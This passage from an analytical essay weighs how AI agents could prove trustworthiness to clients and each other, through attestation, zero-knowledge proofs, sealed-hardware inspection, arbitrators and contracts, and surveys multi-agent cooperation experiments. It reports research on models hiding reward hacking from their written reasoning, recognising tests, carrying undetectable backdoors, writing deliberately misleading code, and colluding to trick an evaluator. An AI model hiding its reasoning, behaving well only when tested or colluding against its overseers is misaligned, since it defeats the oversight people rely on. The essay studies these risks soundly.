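| A complete reply | 124 million | Up to 174 tokens a minute |
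| A complete reply | 270 million | Up to 86 tokens a minute |
| One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |

At these speeds, generating the proof for a 500-token reply from the smallest model would take about three minutes, and commercial agents run on far larger models. The fine-tuning proofs took about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning itself.

Some newer results are better. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a method for proving how well a trained model does on text that an auditor chooses. For a 512-token text, proving the parts of the calculation that the method covers took 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, so proving time grew much more slowly than model size. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim to have proved the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second. That would be fast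 enough for conversation, but the claim comes from a blog post without peer review.

An owner can also save time by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an established method took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, while a new method takes milliseconds. The new method reveals only the values and weights along a path of neurons, so a single check leaves most of the calculation unexamined. An owner with trade secrets may not want to reveal those weights.

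Unlike attestation, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require the client to trust a chip maker. But it covers one output, and the agent might not act on that output. Alice's bank could prevent this by refusing any transfer order without a valid proof. The proof would still only show that the order came from the right model, not that the order was honest.

Bobble could try to prove something more general about its AI, but Alice would have to know what to ask for. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who thinks she is buying a forklift. The seller proves that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel. The buyer pays and receives an elephant, which needs 40 gallons of water a day and suffers if neglected. Everything the seller proved was true, but the buyer would have known which other questions to ask only if she had seen the product.

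### Inspection that releases only a verdict

Stephenson and colleagues therefore propose to let the buyer's agent see everything, but only inside secure hardware. In their setting, an inventor wants money from an investor and faces Arrow's paradox. Each appoints an AI agent, and an "NDAI agreement" proceeds as follows.

1. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives its agent the invention.
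2. Inside the sealed environment, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over the price.
3. If both accept, the environment releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either refuses, the environment deletes everything.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. If there is no protection, the inventor keeps the invention secret and gets 40. In the sealed environment, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30. Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the hardware is secure and the agents faithfully serve their principals, full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome once both sides use the environment.

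The agents can make some mistakes without destroying this benefit. The investor's budget limits how much its agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. The hardware sets a stricter limit, because a more valuable secret gives the hardware's operators more reason to steal it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several operators, so that no operator could steal it alone. How valuable a secret this can protect depends on the chance of detecting a theft and the penalty for it. An inventor whose secret is worth more than that would reveal only part of it.

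Alice could use a similar environment to check whether Bobble's AI is honest. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which an auditor loads tests into secure hardware and a model's owner loads the model. The hardware runs the tests and signs the results, which go into a public register. Users can later verify that they are using the model that passed. The owner doesn't have to show anyone the weights, and the auditor doesn't have to show the owner the tests.

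But a series of verdicts can reveal more than the owner intended. If a buyer could ask seven yes-or-no questions of its choice about a seller's agent, it could find the agent's minimum price among 100 possible prices. The owner therefore has to approve the questions as well as the hardware.

Agents also have to recognise when a sealed environment is safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten language models to act as an inventor's agent and answer an investor's questions about ten inventions. Another model scored how much each reply gave away, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

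| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in secure hardware | 0.45 |
| It is in secure hardware, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is in secure hardware, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

A bare claim of security, which anyone can make, therefore had almost as much effect on average as the same claim with a successful attestation. But the models differed widely. With a successful attestation, Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while the older GPT-4o disclosed much less than it did on the bare claim. The attestations were simulated, and none of the models ran in secure hardware. Still, if other agents responded like this, an owner would have little reason to pay for genuine attestation, except to avoid failing a check.

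### An arbitrator that both sides build

Leskelä considers what agents might do if they can't understand each other at all. Several agents of similar ability could together build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them. It would examine each agent and report whether its commitments were sincere, but it wouldn't punish anyone. Because all the agents would watch the construction, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased the arbitrator.

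The arbitrator could require enormous resources. Leskelä expects that it would have to keep growing as the agents became more capable, and that even a much more capable system might be unable to read a large neural network. The arbitrator might have to judge an agent's honesty partly from the agent's history and from small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

Agents would pay for an arbitrator's verdict only if it cost less than they gained by cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents gain a total of 4 when they move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so they would do better without a verdict on the pair that cost more than 4. Leskelä suggests that the total cost might still be bearable if agents needed the arbitrator only during an unstable early period, before they had made most of their important agreements.

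Agents could use fewer resources by relying on trust that already exists. Suppose agent A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other for years. A and C can then verify an agreement through B, even though neither can read the other's internal states. B could charge for this service, but it could also favour one side.

An arbitrator or go-between also has to be sure it is examining the real agent. If it is given a fake, it will approve the fake, so the agents would have to run on hardware it could check. Two agents could avoid this problem by jointly building a new agent to act for both, since each would know from the start what was in it. But either of the original agents could still secretly work against the new one unless it gave up the means to do so.

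### A small negotiator for a large agent

An agent that is too complex to read could send a simpler one to deal on its behalf. Suppose that two large neural networks each write a negotiating program of a few hundred lines and give it a price limit. The programs negotiate in a sealed environment that releases only their agreement, so both networks stay private. Each network has a reason to send a program that is easy to analyse, because a program like FairBot cooperates only with programs it can analyse.

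Economists call this strategic delegation and usually study delegates whose goals differ from their principals'. Leskelä points out that changing the goals doesn't help others read the delegate if the delegate is as complex as the agent that sent it. One solution is to train a delegate for a single negotiation and let the other side watch the training.

The large agent must also be unable to ignore the agreement. The two charitable funds, which could each give $10,000 to the climate or to street cleaning, could first move the money into an account that only their two negotiating programs controlled. Neither fund's AI could then spend its share on street cleaning after the programs had agreed on the climate. This works because only the money is at stake and the funds can hand it over in advance.

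Bobble could use a small program in a similar way. The program would hold the key to Alice's savings, let the AI buy and sell investments, and block any transfer to an account that wasn't hers. Alice would need to read only the small program, and Bobble could keep its trading method secret. But the AI could still make a deliberately bad trade with a partner of Bobble's, and the program couldn't stop this unless it could detect a bad trade. More sophisticated rules would make the program harder to read. Leskelä similarly argues that simple automatic commitments can't express most complex agreements and handle unforeseen events poorly.

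### Genuine weights can still be unreadable

If Alice has the genuine weights of Bobble's AI, she still has to work out what the AI will do. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested how well people can do this by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

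This is encouraging for clients, but less so for owners. The successful teams had more access than most companies would give a customer, and a dishonest owner could design a model to mislead such an investigation. *Proof of Collusion* warns that an AI might plant backdoors in its own code, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a model that sorts inputs into categories can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find. For some simple kinds of model, even someone with the weights can't detect the backdoor.

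The essay suggests that one AI could let another retrain it to remove any backdoors, using encryption to keep its design private. The first AI would then have to trust the other not to add a backdoor of its own.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Attestation could confirm that a model wrote the reasoning it shows, but not that the reasoning is complete. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen it. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

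The researchers also trained models in situations where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six situations they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. Newer models may behave differently. Even so, a client learns much less from finding no plan to cheat in an agent's reasoning than from finding one.

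If clients start to reject agents because of what their reasoning contains, owners will also gain by training agents to leave out whatever gets them rejected. Reasoning may therefore be most informative when the agent's earnings don't depend on what others read in it.

### When an agent can tell that it is being tested

A client can run an agent and see what it does instead of interpreting it. The AI in the trust game with paid inspection was assumed to be unable to tell a test from a real deal, or at least unable to act on the difference. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models can tell the difference by showing them a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

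An agent that intends to steal can behave honestly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, a single test has a 20 percent chance of catching it, far below the five sixths needed to keep Bobble honest. If it recognised each test independently, ten tests would have an 89 percent chance of catching it at least once. But if all the tests shared the same giveaway, such as unrealistic account numbers, the agent would recognise all of them or none, and the chance of catching it would stay at 20 percent however many tests Alice ran.

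Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs don't solve this problem, because the same genuine program can behave well in the test and badly in the deal. Alice could instead inspect the deal itself, by letting the AI handle her real account while a separate program checks each order before releasing it. The AI would gain nothing by recognising the check, because the program would check every order. This works for orders that someone can judge before they take effect, but not for a trade whose faults appear only months later, or for information that the AI has already sent to someone else.

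### What can be checked cheaply

A client can now check cheaply which program a machine has loaded, if she trusts the chip maker and whoever holds the machine. She can also check that a short program enforces a spending limit, or that an agent's orders come from the same model that passed an audit. If Bobble spends $100 on computing for each deal, an attestation that adds 3 percent costs it $3, a tiny part of its $25,000 profit. But a proof that took a thousand times as much computing as the work would cost $100,000.

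No one can yet cheaply verify that a large model will be honest in untested situations, that its weights contain no backdoor, or that its owner has no other system working against the client. More computing power alone won't solve these problems, because a client can have perfect proof of which model she is dealing with and still not know what it will do.

Owners therefore have the most reason to show the parts of an agent that are simple enough to check and that control something valuable. For Bobble, that means a small program that guards Alice's money. Showing her the AI's weights could expose its trading method and might not make her any more willing to trust it.

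## What current AI agents and agent protocols do

Language models don't usually work out an equilibrium before they act, so they may not respond to being transparent to each other as game theory predicts. Researchers have begun to test this by letting models see each other's programs, scores or promises. In most of these tests, the models don't choose what they reveal.

### Language models that write programs for each other

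In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can tell from a program's code how it will behave. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models were less accurate on programs that acted partly at random.

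An inspection has to catch at least five sixths of planned thefts to keep Bobble honest. If o4-mini were equally good at recognising every kind of program, it would just meet that standard, with little margin when the code was scrambled. Newer models probably read code better, but these programs averaged only 76 lines and weren't written to fool a reader.

The researchers then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Two agents met ten times, and at each meeting their programs played ten rounds. Each program received the other's source code. Between meetings, each agent could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a game in which players moved around a grid collecting coins. A player gained 1 for taking any coin, but the opponent lost 2 if the coin was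 the opponent's colour.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told one group of agents only to maximise their score, and a second group to do so as cooperatively as they could. They told a third group that the opponent would see their code and that they could use its logic or presentation to mislead. These deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the others did, and only they regularly wrote code that seemed mainly meant to mislead, but they didn't score much higher than their opponents. The cooperative agents wrote defences into their programs and lost a moderate number of points to the other two groups.

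The researchers also calculated what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, so letting the agents read each other's code didn't reliably drive out deception. The results also don't show how much of the cooperation came from reading code, because players that meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation without it.

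The agents had free access to each other's code, but their programs examined it most in the first meeting and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and relied on strategies like Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The agents still reacted to what they had seen in earlier meetings, and only about a tenth of their new programs showed no link to the opponent's previous one. Reading the code again during play apparently added little once the agents had a record of earlier meetings.

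### Similarity scores and the reasons agents give

Kundu and colleagues found that most models cooperate when a similarity score is high enough, but they had to explain the score carefully. At first they told each model only that it was a certain percentage similar to its opponent, and models interpreted this in at least three incompatible ways. In the final version, they explained that the score measured how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions, that both agents were still trying to maximise their own points, and that the other agent had the same information.

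The researchers used another model to look for 17 kinds of reason in what the agents wrote before choosing. Agents often mentioned their own payoff at every level of similarity, but rarely the players' combined payoff. As the similarity score rose, they increasingly argued that two players in the same position would reach the same decision, an argument that appeared in up to 96 percent of responses. So the agents mostly cooperated because they thought it would increase their own payoff.

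Several models also responded to changes in the payoffs much as self-interested agents would. In one variant, each player received 3 extra points if the other cooperated. According to the researchers' theory, this lowers the similarity score at which cooperating becomes the better choice from 50 percent to 20 percent. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 accordingly began to cooperate almost every time at scores between 10 and 30 percent. But changing the wording without changing the payoffs also affected behavior. When the score measured the agents' difference instead of their similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero.

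In another experiment, models read each other's work and estimated the similarity themselves, without knowing what the estimate was for. The effect was clearest with questions from a very hard exam. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models captured, from 0 percent if everyone defects to 100 percent if everyone cooperates.

| Basis of the similarity score | Share of the gain captured |
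|---|---|
| How often the two models' answers agreed | 2% |
| A model's estimate from the other's answers | 41% |
| A model's estimate from the other's explanations | 57% |
| A model's estimate from both | 62% |

The models cooperated more after reading explanations of exam answers than after reading the answers alone. Agreement on exam questions may be a poor guide to who will cooperate, and explanations of the answers are hardly better. If agents trust partners whose reasoning sounds like their own, an agent can gain by showing such reasoning even if it doesn't determine what the agent does.

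### Contracts and mediators as substitutes

Agents may not need to read each other's internal states if they can change the game they are playing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this, including contracts that make payments between the players depend on their moves. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a contract could require a player who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 3.

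| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Neither needs to know how the other makes decisions, as long as someone can see the moves and enforce the payment.

The players can also hand their decisions to a mediator, which acts according to a public plan. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 3 and defecting independently earns 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. A player therefore never loses by delegating, and the mediator only needs to know who has delegated.

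In the experiments, the agents wrote the contracts and mediators' plans themselves, then voted on which proposal to use. The experiments also covered repeated play with the same partner and two kinds of reputation system, in which agents changed partners but could see their new partners' records. Six models played four games under each arrangement, making more than 50,000 decisions. The scores below run from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after models that earned more had become more common.

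| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under contracts, mediators, repeated play and the fuller kind of reputation system, so the differences come from how well current models use each one. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier to use because they state exactly how an agent's incentives change, whereas agents have to interpret a record. He cautions that other versions of these arrangements might rank differently.

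The reputation results suggest that more information does not always produce more trust. The models did worse when they could also see the records of their partner's former partners. Under the reputation systems, they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

Contracts greatly reduce what an agent can gain by opening its code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player. If contracts already capture 80 percent of that gain, opening the code can add at most 0.4, and the agent still risks exposing its secrets. If contracts capture nearly all of the gain, as they did after selection, opening the code can add almost nothing.

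However, the contracts in these experiments were enforced automatically, and everyone's moves were visible. Instead of letting Alice inspect its AI, Bobble could put down a deposit that it would lose if the AI stole. Theft earns Bobble $125,000 more than honesty, so a deposit slightly above that amount would be enough if every theft were discovered. If only half were discovered, the deposit would have to exceed $250,000. No deposit would deter misconduct that Alice could never discover, such as an agent secretly copying her data, so she would still need to inspect the AI.

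Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. When all six models were equally common, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have scored if every player had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice. An agent negotiating a contract still has reason to hide the worst terms it would accept.

### Which choices the agents make

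In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what the agents could see.

| Experiment | What is visible | What agents choose |
|---|---|---|
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Each other's programs | What to write, and whether their programs read the other's code |
| Kundu and colleagues | A similarity score | Their move |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Past moves, a contract or a mediator's plan | The terms, whether to delegate, and their move |

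None of these experiments lets an agent decide whether other agents may read its reasoning, and none charges it for reading theirs. Other researchers may have run an experiment that does both.

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, made agents pay to check a teammate's work. Four agents had to escape from a room by combining the answers to four puzzles. Each agent knew only the answer to its own puzzle, but it could pay a coin to see another puzzle and solve it independently. An agent that announced a wrong combination died. If nobody announced a combination, a randomly chosen agent died, so endless checking was dangerous too. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it was wrong.

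When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models learned to check much less than the same models with no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. When the teammate failed twice after three reliable games, Opus rose back to 2.5 checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost six checks per game even with a perfect teammate. It did worst in every scenario where the teammate made mistakes, nearly always because its team had failed to announce an answer.

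These models paid for checks mostly when they were unsure what they would find, as the theory of inspection predicts. But the scripted teammate couldn't take advantage of their trust. By contrast, Alice has to keep inspecting Bobble's AI because Bobble would steal if she relaxed. An agent facing Chen's models could build up a good record, then cheat once they stopped checking. The checks also revealed the puzzle but not how the teammate had reached its answer.

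In Bańka and Chudziak's *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a trader agent proposed trades to a risk manager agent, both running on GPT-4.1. In one version, the trader also submitted up to four checkable claims to explain its proposals, such as that the risk was within the agreed limit. The risk manager audited the claims with some probability and could check a few at random instead of all of them.

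Suppose a bad trade that wins approval earns the trader V, and getting caught costs it L. If honest and false claims take equal effort to produce, lying doesn't pay when the chance of detection is at least V/(V + L). That minimum is 50 percent if V and L are equal, and 10 percent if L is nine times as large as V.

In borderline cases, far more trades won approval when the trader made claims than when it stayed silent. The experiment's rules produced this result, which resembles unravelling, by making the risk manager reject borderline proposals that came without claims. The trader also couldn't choose between the versions with and without claims. The experiment therefore shows that checkable claims are useful to a reader that requires them, but not that a trader would offer them or that a risk manager would become suspicious of silence on its own. Few bad trades won approval at any level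 of auditing, so it is hard to tell how much the audits contributed to the trader's honesty.

The reasons models give for their moves provide a little evidence about whether they would choose to be transparent. Tewolde and colleagues sorted these reasons into categories, and the models almost never cited strategy legibility, which presumably covers making one's play easy for others to read. However, the games offered little opportunity to become more readable, so models might consider it more often if it were an available move.

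Researchers also know little about how much time and computation inspection would take in practice. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, a 2026 paper on agents that negotiate through standard protocols, added a layer that checked their messages and found a modest benefit. The pilot didn't measure the layer's use of time or computation, so it can't show whether the benefit justified it.

### Agents that work for different owners

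Commercial protocols such as Agent2Agent keep agents with different owners closed to each other, which protects the owners' data and intellectual property. Closed agents can still reveal a lot by accident. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents arrange meetings between a professor and students, where each agent could see only its own principal's calendar. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4 and wrote to each other directly, arranging a meeting between the professor and one student took 162 messages on average, although a few would have been enough. After booking the meeting, the agents kept exchanging pleasantries and often passed on their internal reasoning, although nobody had asked for it and they gained nothing by sharing it. Current agents may therefore become partly transparent through habit, and their owners would have reason to correct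 this.

The agents could also leak information without detecting the leak. In one test, five students' agents each asked about the professor's availability on a different weekday. Each request looked harmless, but an adversary who combined the answers could sometimes reconstruct the professor's schedule for the whole week.

Another test shows a limit to what anyone could learn by reading an agent's internal states. The models refused direct requests to lie, so the researchers had a dishonest principal give its agent false information, for example that the other side's existing appointment had been cancelled. The agent passed this on as fact. The deception worked every time when both agents ran on GPT-5.4, and in 20 to 30 percent of runs when one of them ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Reading the deceived agent's reasoning might not have exposed the lie, because the agent had no reason to doubt its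 principal.

Chugh and colleagues propose a layer of software that confirms each agent's identity, blocks or flags messages that break the rules of the task, and helps people investigate misconduct afterwards. They don't propose making the agents' internal states visible, and owners could accept most of the proposal without exposing a model or its plans. An investigation would presumably need some of the agent's records, but the owner would only have to produce them after a dispute.

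### Agents that work for one owner

When one firm owns all the agents in a team, it often has good reason to let them share their internal states. As a language model reads a text, it stores the intermediate numbers it computes in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Agents that run on the same model and read the same text can reuse much of each other's computation. In 2025, Hancheng Ye and colleagues found that teams could reuse more than 70 percent of this computation without doing worse at their tasks. In one test with five agents, the delay before an agent began its reply fell from about 430 milliseconds to about 55.

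Agents can also exchange activations instead of messages. In 2025, Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li paused one model partway through its computation, combined its activations with another model's, and let it continue. This improved results by up to 27 percent compared with exchanging text and used less than a quarter of the computation. That year, Jiaru Zou and colleagues had teams of agents pass on internal numbers instead of written reasoning. The teams generated 71 to 84 percent less text and finished about four times as fast.

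Chugh and colleagues saw a related benefit from sharing information within a single agent. In their first set-up, the professor's agent handled its conversation with each teaching assistant separately and couldn't combine what it learned. When Claude Opus 4.8 acted for the professor, every attempt to arrange a meeting with seven assistants failed. When all the agent's conversations shared one memory, 90 percent of attempts succeeded. But in the experiment with individual student meetings, the shared memory also put other people's privacy at risk, because it led the professor's agent to send students updates about meetings that didn't involve them.

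These teams differ from agents that deal across company boundaries mainly in who receives the gains. Suppose a buying agent and a selling agent could each save $1 in computing costs by sharing their caches, but the seller's cache would reveal its minimum price. As in the earlier bargaining example, this could cut the seller's gain from $30 to $1. If different firms own the agents, the seller's owner loses $29 to save $1. If one firm owns both, the $29 just moves between its accounts, and the firm saves $2.

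Separate owners could reach the same result if the buyer's owner first committed to giving back the $29. They would then need a binding agreement and a way to check that the cache was genuine and revealed nothing else. A $2 saving would rarely justify that effort.

Ownership isn't the only factor in whether agents share internal states. A cache is easiest to reuse when both agents run on the same model, which a single owner can arrange but two unrelated owners usually can't. Activations are also harder for people to read than messages, so an owner that lets its agents exchange activations may find it harder to see what the agents are doing.

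An owner may even want to keep its own agents opaque to each other, so that agents meant to check one another can't easily collude. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Some of those agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, in a joint effort to trick the system evaluating them. OpenAI owned all of these agents but didn't benefit from what they shared.

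## Whether the most capable agents would open themselves to inspection

Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what Bobble's AI will do. If the AI were far more capable than anyone she could hire, she might learn little at any price, and the AI might have less need of her business. Unravelling doesn't settle whether such an agent would open itself to inspection, because it ranks agents by trustworthiness, not capability. An honest agent could still decide that it would lose more than it gained by opening up.

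### What a strong agent could gain

A strong agent gains more from proving that it means well, because others have more to fear from it. If Alice stands to make $25,000 by trusting Bobble's AI and could lose $100,000 to theft, she will trust it without inspecting it when the chance of theft is below 20 percent. If a more capable AI offered her the same profit but could also get into her other accounts and take $1 million in total, she would trust it only if the chance of theft were below about 2.4 percent. The more capable AI therefore needs much better evidence of its honesty, even if it is just as honest as the weaker one.

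A good record may not be enough to show that an agent is trustworthy. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, expects AIs to have more reason than people to stay honest, because an AI that doesn't expect to die would have to hide a misdeed forever. Leskelä is less confident, because if the stakes rise over time, most agents will prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. An agent strong enough to eliminate its competitors may also expect few later dealings in which anyone could punish it. To show that it would keep its word even then, an agent needs evidence beyond its record.

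A strong agent may also want to commit before anyone else does. In a Stackelberg game, a leader visibly commits to a strategy and a follower makes its best reply. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, as Kovařík and colleagues assume, the leader never does worse than in an equilibrium without commitments. It can commit to the strategy it would have used in that equilibrium, and the follower's reply will be at least as good for the leader. In the example of two firms deciding how much to produce, the leader earned 18 instead of 16. A very capable agent might work out a good commitment sooner than its rivals, but it gains the leader's advantage only if they can read its commitment.

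If a highly capable agent opened itself to inspection, its threats could also become credible, which might discourage others from inspecting it. Leskelä argues that promises to cooperate are easier to prove than threats, because the other side often has to help with the proof. A target has little reason to use time and computing power to confirm that a threat against it is real. Simple automatic devices are an exception, since the target can understand them at a glance.

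A strong agent that nobody can understand might be able to redesign itself to be readable. Leskelä suggests that agents could do this if they expected readability to bring them more trade or another competitive advantage. In that case, early AI systems would be bad at making commitments, even if they surpassed people in most other ways, and their successors would be much better at it. The redesign might also save computing power if compact designs turn out to be more efficient than the tangled ones that training produces.

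There is some reason to think that simpler systems can be both capable and easy to inspect. Leskelä cites Cynthia Rudin's argument that many different models can do equally well on a typical prediction task, so some of them are probably easy to understand. But Leskelä doubts that this holds for general intelligence, especially when agents compete and have to use computing power efficiently. Even an agent built from separate, readable parts could use a trustworthy part for an underhand purpose.

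Hall is more optimistic. An agent that can guarantee its own honesty can cooperate profitably in many Prisoner's Dilemmas, so Hall thinks it would keep that ability however much it changed itself. In a talk, Hall suggested that an AI could publish the source code of its utility function, the part that ranks possible outcomes, without revealing everything it knows. AIs that did this could find each other, cooperate, and do better than those that still cheated.

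Revealing only its utility function would protect an agent's methods, but not its bargaining position. A selling agent's utility function shows how much it values the goods, and therefore the lowest price it would accept. This kind of disclosure also requires a utility function that is separate from the rest of the agent. A language model's goals, as far as it has any, are spread through the same weights as everything else it has learned.

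A strong agent that others trusted could also charge to vouch for agents that can't read each other. Leskelä points to the Myerson value, a rule for dividing gains that rewards players who connect others. Suppose A and C could create a surplus of 60 together, but only if B vouches for each to the other. Under this rule, each agent gets 20. If A and C could read each other directly, they would get 30 each and B would get nothing. B therefore profits from being readable while other agents remain unreadable to each other.

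### What could keep it closed

Hall uses the economic principle of comparative advantage to answer the worry that a very strong agent might gain little from trading with weaker ones. Under this principle, both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. For example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while a neighbour, Joe, can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, the skilled worker makes 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys, and they swap 12 widgets for the 8 doohickeys. Without the trade, Joe would have needed four more hours to make 12 widgets, and the skilled worker would have needed another half hour to end up with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys.

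If the skilled worker became ten times faster and Joe did not, the same swap would save the worker only three minutes. Comparative advantage makes some trade worthwhile, but it doesn't ensure that the gain is large enough to justify opening oneself to inspection. Hall acknowledges that differences in ability could be much larger among AIs than among people, and that this could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours.

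A strong agent may also get what it wants without being trusted. It could do a job itself, find a less cautious partner, or penalize those who refuse. If its partners already agree to most of its proposals because they would lose too much by walking away, proving its honesty will win it few extra deals.

A highly capable agent might read its partners without letting them read it. A capable buyer, for example, might work out a seller's minimum price from the seller's messages, without needing permission to inspect its internal states. Weaker agents can protect themselves to some extent by refusing to cooperate without proof, as FairBot does. A strong agent's gain from one-sided reading thus depends on how many weaker agents insist on proof and whether they can do without the deals they turn down.

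Strong agents also tend to have more to lose from inspection than weaker ones, which may have no methods worth copying and few clients worth taking. Rivals will pay more to copy a strong agent's methods, and a single flaw can be expensive if millions of clients rely on the same design. Greater ability doesn't rule out such flaws, as KataGo's defeats showed.

A wide gap in ability also makes it harder for the stronger agent to prove anything by opening itself to inspection. Leskelä remarks that no person could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict its next action, let alone its motives an hour later. The stronger agent may also know what the weaker one would miss and use that to hide its intentions. A sensible weaker agent will therefore discount what it is shown, even when the stronger agent is honest.

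### Putting the two sides together

The following inequality is the author's own illustration. Let S be the total surplus from a deal and a the strong agent's share of it. Let p₀ be the chance of a deal if the agent stays closed and p₁ the chance if it opens. Opening costs it L in exposure losses, such as copied methods, plus any subsidy b that it pays towards the inspection. The agent opens if:

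a × S × (p₁ − p₀) > L + b

Suppose the surplus is 100 and the agent gets 0.7 of it. If opening raises the chance of a deal from 0.4 to 0.9, the agent gains 35 on average. It loses 20 from exposure and pays a subsidy of 7, for a total of 27, so it opens and comes out 8 ahead. If weaker readers understand little of what they see, the chance might rise only to 0.6. The gain would then be 14, which is less than 27, so the agent would stay closed.

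| Situation | Chance if closed | Chance if open | Gain | Opens at a cost of 27? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners can read it well | 40% | 90% | 35 | Yes |
| Partners understand little | 40% | 60% | 14 | No |
| Partners fear it more | 20% | 90% | 49 | Yes |
| Partners can hardly refuse | 70% | 90% | 14 | No |

Greater capability can move an agent into any of these rows. An agent that alarms its partners has the most reason to open itself to inspection, while one that can pressure them has little. Unlike the power to pressure partners, bargaining strength gives an agent more reason to open, because an agent that keeps more of each deal gains more from extra deals. If deals were split equally, the gain in the first row would be only 25, and the agent would stay closed.

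Opening itself to inspection could also reduce the agent's share, for example by showing its partners how much it will concede. If it lost a fifth of the surplus in every deal, its losses would rise by 18, since it makes a deal 90 percent of the time. They would then total 45, more than the gain of 35.

Whether opening itself to inspection benefits an agent also depends on how many partners it has. Suppose the agent suffers the exposure loss of 20 only once but pays the subsidy of 7 for each partner. Even if partners understand little, it gains 14 − 7 = 7 from each, so opening is worthwhile with three or more partners. But if the agent loses another 20 to each partner that exploits what it learns, adding partners increases the total loss.

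An inspector that both sides trust could improve the result. If it understood the agent well enough to raise the chance of a deal to 80 percent, the agent would gain 28. If the inspector also kept what it saw confidential, so that the agent lost only 5 from exposure, the agent would still benefit as long as the inspection fee was below 23.

### What AI developers show and what they withhold

AI developers face a similar choice about how much to reveal. Their conduct is only indirect evidence about agents, because the companies, rather than their models, set the disclosure policies. Those policies reflect the companies' incentives, and an agent with goals of its own might choose differently.

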